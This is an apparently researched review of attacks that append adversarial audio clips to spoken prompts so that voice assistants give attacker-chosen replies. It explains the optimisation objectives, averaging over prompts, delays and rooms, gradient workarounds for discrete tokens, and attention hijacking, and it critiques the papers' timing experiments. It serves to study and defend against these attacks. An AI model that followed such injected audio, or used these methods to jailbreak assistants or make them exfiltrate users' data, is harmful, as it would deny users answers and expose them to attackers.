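# Robustness of audio-language models to adversarial audio appended to spoken prompts

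## Audio-language models, spoken prompts and appended clips

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text, speech or both. These models run the voice modes of chat assistants, and companies also build voice systems into smart speakers, cars, telephone lines and information kiosks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation.

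Spoken prompts have less clear boundaries than typed ones because a microphone picks up everything in the room, and software has to work out where the user's question ends. A sound that somebody else plays just after the user finishes talking can therefore reach the model as part of the question. An appended clip is adversarial audio that arrives in this way. Attackers make one by taking a carrier (ordinary speech, a sound effect or music) and adding a perturbation, a computed change that steers the model's answer.

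### How sound becomes model input

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* that they were the first to attack these models as someone who can only add audio after the user's prompt. They describe an audio-language model as a function with two inputs, audio and text. The user supplies only the audio. The system adds the text, which the user doesn't see. This text consists of standing instructions and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

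A cascaded system chains three separately trained models. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a text-only language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. The language model receives only the text, so it loses tone and background sound, and the recogniser's mistakes carry over into the reply. Running the models one after another also makes the system slow.

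An end-to-end model processes sound representations directly, without first transcribing to text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into an acoustic encoder that converts the waveform into numbers, a projector that maps those numbers into the space where the language model represents text, and the language model itself. In a continuous design, such as the open models Qwen2-Audio and Mini-Omni, the language model receives vectors of real numbers alongside its text input. In a discrete design, such as SpeechGPT, a further step matches each short segment of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model treats these entries as additional words in its vocabulary. A few models combine the two designs.

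Luo and colleagues point out that discrete tokens may lose acoustic cues relevant to safety, while continuous representations keep that detail and so give an attacker more to exploit. An attacker who has the weights of a continuous model can also calculate directly how a small change in the sound will change the answer. The optimisation method used to make most appended clips is based on this calculation.

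Architecture also determines which attacks carry over from text. Chen, Song and colleagues applied five text jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests, converted the results to speech and played them to four models. The jailbreaks written in ordinary language still worked against the cascaded system, FunAudioLLM, because its recogniser turned them back into the original text. The average success rate was 9.1% against the end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% for text attacks on text models. Part of the reason is that text jailbreaks are long, and some speech encoders accept no more than 30 seconds of audio. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that end-to-end models are safer, and the same researchers had far more success with audio they computed for the attack.

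### How a system detects the end of a turn

Most voice systems work in turns, so they need a rule for when the user has finished. Voice activity detection (VAD) classifies stretches of audio as speech or non-speech, and the simplest rule ends the turn after a fixed length of silence. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, lists this rule as the default and shows an example setting of 500 milliseconds. Google Cloud's guide for its Gemini Live models, *Configure language and voice*, uses 100 milliseconds in an example. Developers can change both settings.

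With any fixed wait, a voice system either interrupts people who pause or responds late to people who have finished (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, 2026). Newer detectors therefore look for other signs that the speaker has finished. OpenAI offers a "semantic" mode that estimates from the user's words whether the sentence is complete, and waits longer after a trailing "ummm". The voice system described in *FireRedChat* (2025) also uses meaning to detect the end of a turn. Its detector averaged about 95% accuracy on a public test of finished and unfinished utterances in Chinese and English.

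Sharon, A and colleagues (2026), in *Less can be More*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about words. They trained one small classifier on every combination of acoustic features, prosody (here pitch and the length of silence) and text, and tested each version on 5,000 utterances from English business telephone calls. The version using acoustic features and prosody did best, firing too early on 7.8% of utterances and otherwise responding with a median delay of 400 milliseconds. Text alone produced more than five premature triggers per utterance, because a person who speaks for ten seconds usually completes several sentences. They warn that text may help more in noisy settings or other languages. Their recordings contained ordinary telephone speech, so the figures don't show how a detector responds to a sound that someone deliberately plays in the gap.

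For appended clips, the gap between the user's last word and the end of the turn matters most. It usually lasts a few hundred milliseconds, whichever cue a turn-based system relies on.

Some newer systems have no such moment. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, so it takes in audio and produces speech at the same time. OpenAI's engineers removed the separate turn detector from the audio path and now stream sound into the model continuously, according to Uberti and Malkani's *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI 开放 GPT-Live-1.1 API* (IT之家, 2026) says that OpenAI made the next version the default for paying ChatGPT subscribers in October and opened it to outside developers in November.

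An attacker facing a full-duplex model does not have to add audio before a detector ends the user's turn, but this does not necessarily make the attack easier. OpenAI claims that GPT-Live focuses on the user's voice better than its predecessor when there is traffic or nearby conversation, though the claim concerns everyday noise, not sound computed to steer the model. Uberti and Malkani also mention that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, which a server reconstructs afterwards from partial transcripts and timing. A clip with no words might leave little trace in those messages.

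### One request, with and without a clip

Suppose someone asks a kitchen speaker how long to boil an egg. The microphone records the question, and a detector ends the turn after half a second of silence. An encoder converts the recording for the language model, which generates an answer, and the speaker plays it.

Now suppose that another device in the kitchen plays a short clip just after the word "egg". The time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the clip is the delay. If the delay is shorter than the silence that the detector waits for, question and clip end up in one turn. A clip loud enough to count as speech restarts the count, so the turn stays open until the clip is over. Chen, Song and colleagues write the resulting input as

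xᵘ ‖ (x⁰ + δ)

where xᵘ is the user's prompt, x⁰ the carrier, δ the perturbation and ‖ means "followed by". An end-to-end model receives this as a single stretch of sound. If the attack works, the reply opens with the words the attacker chose, and the person hears nothing about eggs. In a cascaded system the recogniser stands in between. It transcribes the question and any words it finds in the clip, and the rest of the clip's sound never reaches the language model.

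A clip may also arrive too late, after the user's turn has closed. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that it would still succeed, because current models keep taking in audio after they detect the end of the user's speech, and new sound makes them interrupt or adjust the reply. This is their reasoning, not a test result. According to Google's documentation, Gemini Live cancels the reply in progress when it detects an interruption and keeps only what it has already sent, which supports part of the argument. But the detector may not classify music or rain as an interruption. If it does, the clip would begin a new turn after a half-delivered answer, although the attacker computed it to directly follow a question. Only an experiment can show whether the clip would still steer the model.

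### Who controls the words

A user-attacker, whom Chen, Song and colleagues call the "strong adversary", writes the whole prompt. This is typically someone who wants a model to give them something it normally withholds. They know exactly what the prompt says and how long it lasts, can try again after a failure, and don't need to hide the attack from anyone nearby.

A third-party attacker can add or alter audio but does not control what the user says. Chen, Song and colleagues study a "weak adversary", who can only add audio after the prompt. Their examples are a malicious household member or hijacked device near a smart speaker, someone tampering with the sources that a meeting-room assistant draws on, and a portable loudspeaker beside a public kiosk. The appended case deserves separate study because the user is the victim. An attacker who does not know the question cannot compute a clip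 for it, and so needs a universal clip, one that works after many prompts, including unseen ones. Two of the four earlier optimisation-based attacks that Chen, Song and colleagues list laid the perturbation over the speech itself, which requires knowing when the user will talk and for how long. The user is also within earshot, so a clip that audibly issues a command reveals the attack.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, study a different third party, who tampers with audio that the user later gives to the assistant, such as a meeting recording to transcribe or a song to identify. This attacker neither sees nor controls the user's instructions. Their method, AudioHijack, must therefore work with an unknown prompt, as an appended clip must, but the altered sound need not come after the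 user's words. They list AudioJailbreak among earlier attacks that assume full control over the user's speech, which is true of its strong adversary but not its weak one.

"Weak" refers to the attacker's control over the conversation, not knowledge of the model. In both papers' main experiments, the attacker has the model's weights. Both papers also report some success against commercial systems without access to their weights.

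### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, transcript attacks and backdoors

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection replaces the user's instruction with somebody else's. The injected output may be harmless in itself, but the user doesn't get what they asked for, or the model takes an action they never requested. Chen, Wang and colleagues, for example, made models refuse ordinary prompts and misuse tools.

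Papers do not use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker controls the entire input, and call an attack indirect injection when the attacker can change only the data. Chen, Song and colleagues call all their attacks jailbreaks, including their main third-party test, in which they appended clips to 50 everyday questions and counted a success when the model answered with a fixed refusal. A refusal breaks no content policy, so this is prompt injection that denies the user service. The success rates from that test are weak evidence of whether an appended clip can make a model produce forbidden content.

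Earlier attacks altered a recording only to make a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong sentence. This can have serious consequences in a cascaded system, where the false transcript becomes the language model's prompt, but an end-to-end model has no intermediate transcript to corrupt. An attack on a recogniser typically specifies the full false transcription, whereas Chen, Song and colleagues specify only the opening words of the reply and depend on the model to continue in the same direction.

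Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, define a backdoor as a hidden rule that makes a model produce an attacker-chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The attacker needs access to the model before anyone uses it, and plants the rule during training, often while fine-tuning a finished model on new examples. Earlier researchers used ultrasonic signals, birdsong and footsteps as triggers, while Krčo and colleagues used a particular person's voice. They fine-tuned the speech recogniser Whisper-medium with two minutes of real recordings of the target and eighteen minutes of cloned speech. The altered recogniser replaced the transcript with the attacker's phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of that person and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers.

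A birdsong trigger and an appended clip with birdsong as its carrier might sound alike to a listener, but the trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with, while the appended clip works on a model as released. Krčo and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean data removed their backdoor, but appended clips don't depend on a planted rule that a developer could remove.

### Two ways of counting success

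Some audio-language models choose their words partly at random, so the same audio can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen, Song and colleagues therefore ran every prompt ten times and reported both the per-trial success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the per-prompt success rate, which is the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten attempts. They excluded prompts that produced the attacker's intended result without an attack. When the attacker was the user, a separate classifier model judged whether the output was harmful. When the attacker was a third party, the researchers checked whether the reply began with the chosen words.

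The two rates can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A clip that succeeds on 5% of attempts would therefore count as successful on about 40% of prompts. A per-trial rate of 1% becomes about 10%, and 20% becomes about 89%.

Real results seldom follow the formula, because some prompts are easier to attack than others and successes cluster on those prompts. In one user-attacker test on Mini-Omni, Chen, Song and colleagues measured a per-trial rate of 40.3% and a per-prompt rate of 70.0%, whereas independent attempts with equal odds would have given a per-prompt rate above 99%. On LLaMA-Omni the two rates were the same (53.6% in one setting), as happens when a model answers a given recording the same way every time. The formula therefore can't be used to calculate one rate from the other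 when a paper reports only one.

The per-prompt rate suits an attacker who is also the user, since they can keep trying until one attempt works. A third-party attacker normally gets one chance per question, and a victim who hears the same odd noise ten times will become suspicious. If a clip plays after each visitor's question at a kiosk, the per-trial rate estimates the share of visitors who get the attacker's answer.

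## How a clip is optimised to steer the answer

Chen, Song and colleagues make an appended clip by calculating how a small change at each point of the sound wave would alter the probability of a chosen reply. They then repeatedly adjust the sound to make that reply more likely. What the finished clip can do depends on the objective, the goal they set for this process.

### The objective

In the paper, which they released in May 2025 and later revised, the objective for a third-party attacker is

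min over δ of L( M( xᵘ ‖ (x⁰ + δ) ), yₜ ), where x⁰ + δ must be valid audio

As before, xᵘ is the user's spoken prompt, x⁰ the carrier, δ the perturbation, and ‖ means "followed by". M is the audio-language model, and M( … ) is its output for the whole recording. The target yₜ is the phrase the attacker wants the reply to begin with. L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the target phrase a higher probability. "Valid audio" means every point of the wave stays within the range a sound file can store. The attacker changes only δ, looking for the value that makes L as small as possible.

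The objective comes from an attack on text models by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already produced. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target phrase:

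L = −log [ p(y₁ | input) × p(y₂ | input, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | input, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

If the model samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, its reply opens with the target on about 90% of attempts at a loss of 0.1 and about 10% at a loss of 2.3.

The objective does not limit the size of δ. The victim hears a third-party attacker's clip as a separate sound, so the perturbation need not be quiet. Chen, Song and colleagues do limit δ when a user-attacker wants one perturbation for many spoken requests, because a large δ would drown out the request the model is supposed to answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose attacker alters a recording the user wants to use, add a penalty for audible differences from the original.

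An attacker could also target an earlier stage of the model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal perturbation for Qwen2-Audio that is optimised using only the audio encoder. The attack succeeds if the model's transcription exactly matches a chosen command, so it controls the words the model recognises and affects the reply only indirectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues considered matching the internal representation of a sound to that of a written instruction, but rejected the idea because models represent audio and text differently enough to make the results unstable.

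### Why the opening can decide the rest

Zou and colleagues specified only the opening of the reply for two reasons. Most requests have many possible answers, and the one an attacker writes out in full may be improbable for the model. A full answer also fits only one question, while they wanted a suffix that works for many. They expected a model that had begun by agreeing to continue, since each new word depends on the words before it.

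In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on the text models Llama-2 and Gemma. They found that each safety-trained model differed from its version without safety training mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. When they forced the Llama-2 without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with the opening words of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more words.

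*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mostly changes the start of a reply because the later words of a refusal are easy to predict once it has begun, so the model learns little from them. The paper also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, since an attacker can get round safety training by inserting harmful text partway through a reply.

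A bad opening does not always lead to a bad answer, however. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that text models refused more strongly when researchers reinserted, mid-reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The models therefore still hold information that the request is harmful, even after a bad start.

Audio-language models also sometimes produce the target opening and then fail to continue as the attacker intended. While testing a safety classifier on their user-attacker results, Chen, Song and colleagues found replies that repeated the request in the target's agreeable form and then added nothing useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues noticed that VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected a false claim that the attack had just made them state. They also tested a target sentence meant to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the contents to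 the attacker. Voxtral-Mini produced the sentence in 89% of trials but completed the actions in only 59%. It often failed to complete them because it asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The main third-party test by Chen, Song and colleagues hardly depends on this theory, because its target was a complete refusal that needed no continuation. They also tried other targets, including the start of a sentence that reveals a phone number. That target had a 100% success rate, but replies counted as successes whether or not a number followed, so the figure measures only control of the opening.

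The two kinds of attacker also want different things from the target phrase. Zou and colleagues found that aiming only for a first word such as "Sure" was risky, because a suffix could produce it by making the model drop the question and do something else, so they made the target repeat the user's request. An attacker who wants to deny a victim an answer wants the model to drop the question, which makes the task easier. Chen, Song and colleagues give this as one probable reason why their appended clips reached nearly 100% success in sample-specific tests. They also suggest that safety training rarely covers a strange refusal after an innocent question.

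### Averaging over prompts, delays and rooms

The objective so far assumes that the attacker knows the user's prompt, when the clip starts and how the room sounds. Chen, Song and colleagues relax each assumption by averaging the loss over examples.

For the prompt, they collect K ordinary questions, x₁ᵘ to x_Kᵘ, and minimise the mean loss:

min over δ of (1/K) Σᵢ L( M( xᵢᵘ ‖ (x⁰ + δ) ), yₜ )

To produce a universal clip, the optimisation minimises the average loss over a set of questions. A perturbation that works only because of a peculiarity of one question has a high loss on the others, so averaging favours changes that work after all of them. Clips optimised without averaging almost never succeeded on new questions.

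Each optimisation step inserts a gap of random length τ between the question and the clip. The paper has no separate sum over gap lengths, but using random gaps over many steps has the effect of averaging over them. This is meant to keep the clip from depending on an exact starting time, which no attacker can hit reliably. In laboratory tests, success stayed near 100% for gaps of up to 100 milliseconds.

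For the room, they use room impulse responses, r₁ to r_R. When a loudspeaker plays a clip indoors, the microphone picks up the direct sound together with many delayed and weakened copies from the walls and furniture. An impulse response describes this pattern for one position in one room. Combining it with a clip, an operation called convolution and written ⊗, gives the clip as it would sound there:

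min over δ of (1/R) Σⱼ L( M( xᵘ ‖ ((x⁰ + δ) ⊗ rⱼ) ), yₜ )

This average is meant to keep the clip effective despite echoes. Clips made without it failed completely in a real room, even though only the file format limited the size of δ.

The full algorithm combines all three. At each step it draws a gap, several questions and several rooms, averages the losses and adjusts δ once. With ‖τ for "followed, after a gap τ, by", the combined objective amounts to

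min over δ of the average over i, j and τ of L( M( xᵢᵘ ‖τ ((x⁰ + δ) ⊗ rⱼ) ), yₜ )

Expectation over transformation is the general technique of varying whatever the attacker can't control and looking for a perturbation that works on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues apply it to the user's instructions, both typed and spoken. A perturbation that has to work under more conditions is harder to find. The universal perturbations that Chen, Song and colleagues made for attackers who are themselves the user generally succeeded less often than sample-specific ones.

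The formula also omits some features of a real room. It adds echoes to the clip but not to the user's speech, and it has no term for background noise or for how a particular loudspeaker and microphone change the sound.

### Why discrete tokens block the calculation

The method needs the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each point of the waveform changes. In a continuous model, every step from sound to reply is smooth, so software can calculate the gradient exactly.

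In a discrete model, the step that matches sound to codebook entries is not smooth. For each segment t, the model replaces the encoder's vector eₜ with the number of the nearest entry cₖ:

zₜ = the k for which the distance ‖eₜ − cₖ‖ is smallest

A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the same entry nearest, so nothing after this step changes and the gradient is zero. If the change is just large enough to make another entry nearest, the result jumps, and a jump has no gradient. In both cases, the attacker has no gradient to show how to adjust the sound. Chen, Song and colleagues therefore attacked discrete models only with audio computed for continuous ones.

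Chen, Wang and colleagues use random sampling to get a gradient through the replacement step. They explain that a common workaround, which treats the step as if it had passed the vector through unchanged, doesn't work here because the encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors have different lengths. Instead, they give each codebook entry a weight that is larger the closer the entry lies to eₜ, with some random noise, and use the weights to blend all the entries' vectors. The blend changes smoothly with the sound, so it has a gradient. They still calculate the loss with a single entry, as the real model would, and use the blend only to work out the direction of the next adjustment. The gradient is therefore an estimate, because it belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one the model performs.

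The estimate was good enough for most of the models that Chen, Wang and colleagues tried. Excluding SpeechGPT, the target phrase appeared in more than 91% of trials on average across discrete, continuous and hybrid designs. On SpeechGPT, the rate was between 23% and 57%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. The researchers attribute this to SpeechGPT's codebook of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two discrete models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio. A small codebook gives an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the codebook size in one model, and SpeechGPT may differ from the others in other relevant ways.

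*AdvWave* (2024) avoids the problem by first finding audio tokens that would produce the target reply, then adjusting the waveform until the encoder turns it into those tokens. Discrete tokens make an attack harder to compute, but the results on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio suggest that developers can't rely on them as a defence.

### Competition for attention

A language model computes each new token from a weighted mixture of earlier ones. These attention weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one part of the input leaves less for the rest. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspected that their adversarial audio failed with unfamiliar instructions because the user's words received too much weight.

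They measured W_d, the average attention that the tokens of the target reply pay to the adversarial audio, and added a term to the objective:

L_att = max( κ − W_d, 0 )

The total loss is L_adv + α L_pen + β L_att. L_adv is the target loss averaged over many instructions, and L_pen penalises audible changes. L_att raises the loss when the audio's share falls below a floor κ and has no effect above it. The coefficients α and β weight L_pen and L_att.

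In successful attacks, more of the model's attention went to the adversarial audio, whereas in failed attacks with unseen instructions, attention shifted to the user's context. The audio's share of attention also rose steadily during optimisation when the researchers left out the attention term. This suggests that gaining attention is part of how these attacks work, although the observations show only a correlation between attention and success.

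A more informative test is to change attention deliberately. On Voxtral-Mini, adding the attention term to an attack optimised for a single context raised its success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points, depending on the misbehaviour. For attacks optimised over many instructions, the gain was 1 to 14 points. Single-context attacks succeeded in 18% to 65% of trials and many-instruction attacks in more than 77%, so training on varied instructions contributed more than the attention term.

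Long recordings gave similar results. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered a 15-second segment in recordings lasting one to ten minutes and played them to Gemma-3n. The success rate fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones. Altering a 30-second segment of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. One would expect this if longer recordings contain more tokens that compete with the altered ones, although other effects of length could contribute.

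In a more direct test on text models, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*) took 1,000 successful jailbreaks made with the method of Zou and colleagues. They blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to the last few tokens before the reply, which belong to the chat format, not the user's message. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Copying the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated the last of these tokens more strongly.

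Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that the suffix's effect on the opening words only partly explains why such attacks succeed. When they forced the reply to begin with agreement, blocking the suffix's attention still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

An appended clip is in the same position as a text suffix, immediately before the model's turn, so it may work in the same way. Chen, Song and colleagues did not measure attention, and Chen, Wang and colleagues used recordings that were not appended clips. Neither group repeated the blocking test on audio.

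### Text suffixes and jailbreaks read aloud

Chen, Song and colleagues put the adversarial audio last, an idea they took from the text suffixes of Zou and colleagues, but audio and text are optimised differently. A text suffix consists of whole tokens, which an attacker can replace but not change slightly, so Zou and colleagues used gradients to pick out promising replacements and then ran the model to see which ones lowered the loss. A sound wave has thousands of values per second, and an attacker can change each one by a tiny amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

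Zou and colleagues also reported that an earlier text attack never produced an exact match with its target. That attack was based on the same sampling technique that Chen, Wang and colleagues later used for audio. The outcomes probably differ because a text attacker must end up with a string of real tokens, whereas an audio attacker can keep any waveform and handles discrete tokens only at one step inside the model.

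A simpler approach is to have a speech synthesiser read a finished text jailbreak aloud. Chen, Song and colleagues used this method to get the 9.1% success rate for end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% for text attacks on text models. Both are per-prompt rates, which are a generous measure of attack success.

Much of the failure was due to length. Read aloud, the four jailbreaks written in ordinary language lasted 41 to 136 seconds on average, over the encoders' 30-second limit. They took up 1,175 to 4,082 audio tokens, eight to ten times as many as the written versions, and SpeechGPT accepts only 512. In one example, the jailbreak began with a sample question and answer and put the real request at the end. Qwen2-Audio answered the sample question and ignored the request.

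On average, 7% of the characters in Zou and colleagues' suffixes were punctuation marks, which a synthesiser can't pronounce. The suffixes also contained invented words, and Whisper's transcripts of the spoken versions had a word error rate of 49%. This explains why the spoken suffixes failed on the cascaded system, which depends on a transcript, and did somewhat better on end-to-end models.

Harmful requests without a jailbreak generally succeeded more often when spoken than when typed. SpeechGPT was the main exception. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models more thoroughly to refuse typed requests than spoken ones. Clips optimised as sound don't depend on anyone pronouncing or transcribing them, and some clips half a second long worked in laboratory tests.

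### What the objective does not guarantee

The attacker can't tell from the objective how low optimisation will bring the loss, and the search may end with a clip that rarely works. A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better method might find a perturbation that this one missed.

For a single recording, the final loss can be converted into a probability of the attacker's opening words. The average over several recordings is less informative. For example, if a clip has a loss of 0.1 after nine of the sampled questions and 5 after the tenth, the average is 0.59, but the person who asks the tenth question would get the attacker's opening less than 1% of the time.

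The averages also cover only what the attacker sampled. Chen, Song and colleagues drew their questions from one collection and tested the clips on other questions from the same collection. Success on that test is good evidence that the clips work with similar questions, but weaker evidence that they work when people speak another language or hesitate halfway through a sentence. The formula contains a single question and no earlier conversation. The sampled delays reached 100 milliseconds, but a turn detector may wait 500 milliseconds before ending the user's turn, so a clip could start after the longest sampled delay and still fall within that turn.

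The attacker also computes the loss with one exact set of weights, so if the developer updates the model, the attacker has to test the clip again to see whether it still works.

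## Laboratory tests of timing and delay

Chen, Song and colleagues put random gaps between the question and the adversarial clip during optimisation because an attacker's device needs time to react to the end of speech. They then tested whether the finished clips worked after gaps of different lengths.

### The delay experiment

Chen, Song and colleagues tested one model, Qwen-Audio, with one kind of clip, which they call "Base". Its carrier is a voice that openly tells the model to refuse, so the user can hear what the clip is for. They varied the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds in steps of 10, and the per-trial and per-prompt success rates both stayed near 100%. They conclude that random gaps during optimisation produce clips that tolerate delay.

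The researchers built a device that detects the end of a question and triggers a smart speaker, and measured an average gap of 25 milliseconds. They set the longest random gap in the optimisation at four times that average, 100 milliseconds, and tested delays up to the same limit. The optimisation had therefore already covered every delay in the test, so success within that range is to be expected if the optimisation worked. That success is weak evidence about a delay of 200 or 500 milliseconds, and the researchers report no results above 100 milliseconds in the paper or its supplement.

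The experiment is one of the sample-specific tests, in which each clip is optimised for one question and played after that question. A third-party attacker would need universal clips, and some kinds of these succeeded only about three-quarters of the time on Qwen-Audio even with no gap, so they may tolerate less delay.

The test also lacks a control. Chen, Song and colleagues compared clips optimised on one question and on several, and with and without room echoes, but not with and without random gaps. The experiment therefore can't show that the gaps caused the tolerance, since clips optimised with no gap might have tolerated 100 milliseconds just as well.

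A model can recognise a spoken instruction whether it starts 10 or 90 milliseconds after the question, and Chen, Song and colleagues mention that some of their carriers succeeded with no perturbation at all. The words in a "Base" clip may therefore account for part of its tolerance to delay. Clips made from birdsong or music would have been a harder test because they contain no instruction and depend on the perturbation, but Chen, Song and colleagues did not publish delay results for them.

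Success rates this close to 100% can also hide a gradual weakening of the clips. With the loss described earlier, a value of 0.001 means the model opens with the target phrase 99.9% of the time, and 0.05 means 95.1%, so a delay could multiply the loss by fifty and lower the success rate by only about five percentage points. Reporting the loss at each delay would have shown whether the clips were getting weaker. The main third-party tests also used 50 questions, so even if a clip worked on all 50 at some delay, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

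Because success varied so little with delay, the researchers left no gap between the question and the clip when they evaluated clips in their other digital tests. The third-party success rates for seven more models and four more kinds of clip were therefore measured with sound that started as soon as the question ended. Some gap was unavoidable in their tests with real loudspeakers, but they don't say how long it was.

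### An example with encoder frames

An audio encoder typically starts by turning the waveform into a spectrogram, a table in which each column describes the frequencies present in a short stretch of sound. The columns start at a fixed interval, called the step. Chen, Song and colleagues don't state the step for Qwen-Audio, but if it is 10 milliseconds, a common value, each step covers 160 measurements at 16,000 measurements per second.

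Now suppose that a question lasts 2.004 seconds. With no delay, the clip starts 4 milliseconds after the beginning of a step. A delay changes the starting time as follows:

| Delay (ms) | Clip starts at (s) | Position within the 10 ms step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.004 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.014 | 4 |
| 20 | 2.024 | 4 |
| 25 | 2.029 | 9 |
| 30 | 2.034 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.104 | 4 |

Every delay in the experiment was a multiple of 10 milliseconds. If the spectrogram's step is also 10 milliseconds, the clip always started at the same point within a step, and each delay would only move its pattern along by one to ten columns, apart from changes in the columns at its edges. A delay of 25 milliseconds, the average that the researchers measured with their device, would instead shift the column boundaries by 5 milliseconds relative to the clip and change the numbers in every column. With a 10-millisecond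 step, the experiment did not test this kind of misalignment.

Such a small shift hardly matters for ordinary speech, but it might matter for a perturbation, because optimisation can exploit fine detail in the encoder's input. Nobody controls the alignment in a room, because sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel one metre, so moving the loudspeaker slightly changes it.

Some evidence suggests that the clips would still work wherever they started within a step. The optimisation draws each gap from a continuous range, so unless the software rounds the values, it has already sampled starting points throughout the step. The universal clips also give indirect evidence, because they succeeded after most test questions. Those questions varied in length, with a mean of 6.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.3 seconds, so even with no added gap, a clip would start at a different point within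 a step after almost every question.

Later stages of a model often merge neighbouring columns. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* that Qwen2-Audio, the successor to Qwen-Audio, halves the number of encoder outputs before passing them to the language model. If Qwen-Audio also merges columns, so that one unit of its input covers 20 or 40 milliseconds of sound, a delay of 10 or 30 milliseconds does not move the clip by a whole number of units. The experiment included those delays, and the success rate stayed near 100%.

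### Whether a device can react in 25 milliseconds

Even a good turn detector needs much longer than 25 milliseconds to establish that someone has finished speaking. The best one that Sharon and colleagues built took a median of 400 milliseconds. An attacker's device has the same problem, because a short silence can be a pause for breath or part of a word. The consonants "p" and "t" contain a silence that often lasts longer than 25 milliseconds.

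Chen, Song and colleagues recognise that a pause in the middle of a question could trigger the device too soon, so that the clip overlaps with the user's remaining words. They argue that this is rare because modern detectors wait for a set period of silence, such as 500 milliseconds, and add that an attacker could use a detector that also considers whether the sentence is complete. They assume that the device can avoid most false starts and also react almost at once, but a device that waits for 500 milliseconds of silence can't start a clip 25 milliseconds after the last word.

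The 25-millisecond figure may measure only part of the gap between the user's prompt and the clip. The researchers call it the average length of that gap when they describe the delay experiment, but elsewhere they call it the detector's latency, which could mean only the time the software needs once it has received enough silence. They also don't report how much the gap varied. Even with an average of 25 milliseconds, occasional gaps could have exceeded 100 milliseconds, and there are no results for gaps that long.

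The clip also has to start before the assistant's own detector ends the turn. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that assistants wait to avoid cutting people off, and that an attacker can set the device to wait no longer than the assistant does. This is reasonable, since a device that waits 300 milliseconds would start the clip before an assistant that waits 500 ends the turn. But the gap between the speech and the clip is then at least 300 milliseconds, three times the longest delay they tested.

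Delays of a few hundred milliseconds are therefore the most realistic for an attacker who wants to avoid interrupting the user, but the experiment did not include them. A clip might still work after such a gap, especially if its carrier contains a spoken instruction. A researcher could also sample longer gaps during optimisation in the same way, but it is not known how much success would fall if one clip had to cover a wider range of delays.

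The contents of the gap could matter as well. Software can leave the gap silent in a digital test, but in a room it contains background noise and the echo of the user's last word, which can take several hundred milliseconds to fade. The optimisation leaves out that echo, so a gap in a recording is simpler than one in a real room.

### Clips that arrive after the turn has ended

If the attacker's device is too slow, the assistant will have ended the turn before the clip starts. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that the attack would still work in this case. They introduce this argument with "We find that", which sounds like an experimental result, but they report no test in which a clip arrived late.

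In the digital tests, the model received a complete recording with the question and clip already joined, and it started its reply only after the recording ended. The tests used no turn detector, and the clip could not interrupt a reply because none had started.

The effect of a late clip probably depends on how late it is. Suppose an assistant ends the turn 500 milliseconds after the user's last word and starts speaking 500 milliseconds after that. A clip that begins 300 milliseconds after the last word becomes part of the question. If the clip begins at 700 milliseconds, the turn is over but the assistant hasn't started speaking. The system might ignore the sound, treat it as a new turn, or cancel the planned reply and start again with everything it has received. Only a restart gives the model the question followed directly by the clip, as in the optimisation, and the gap is seven times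 longer than any in the experiment.

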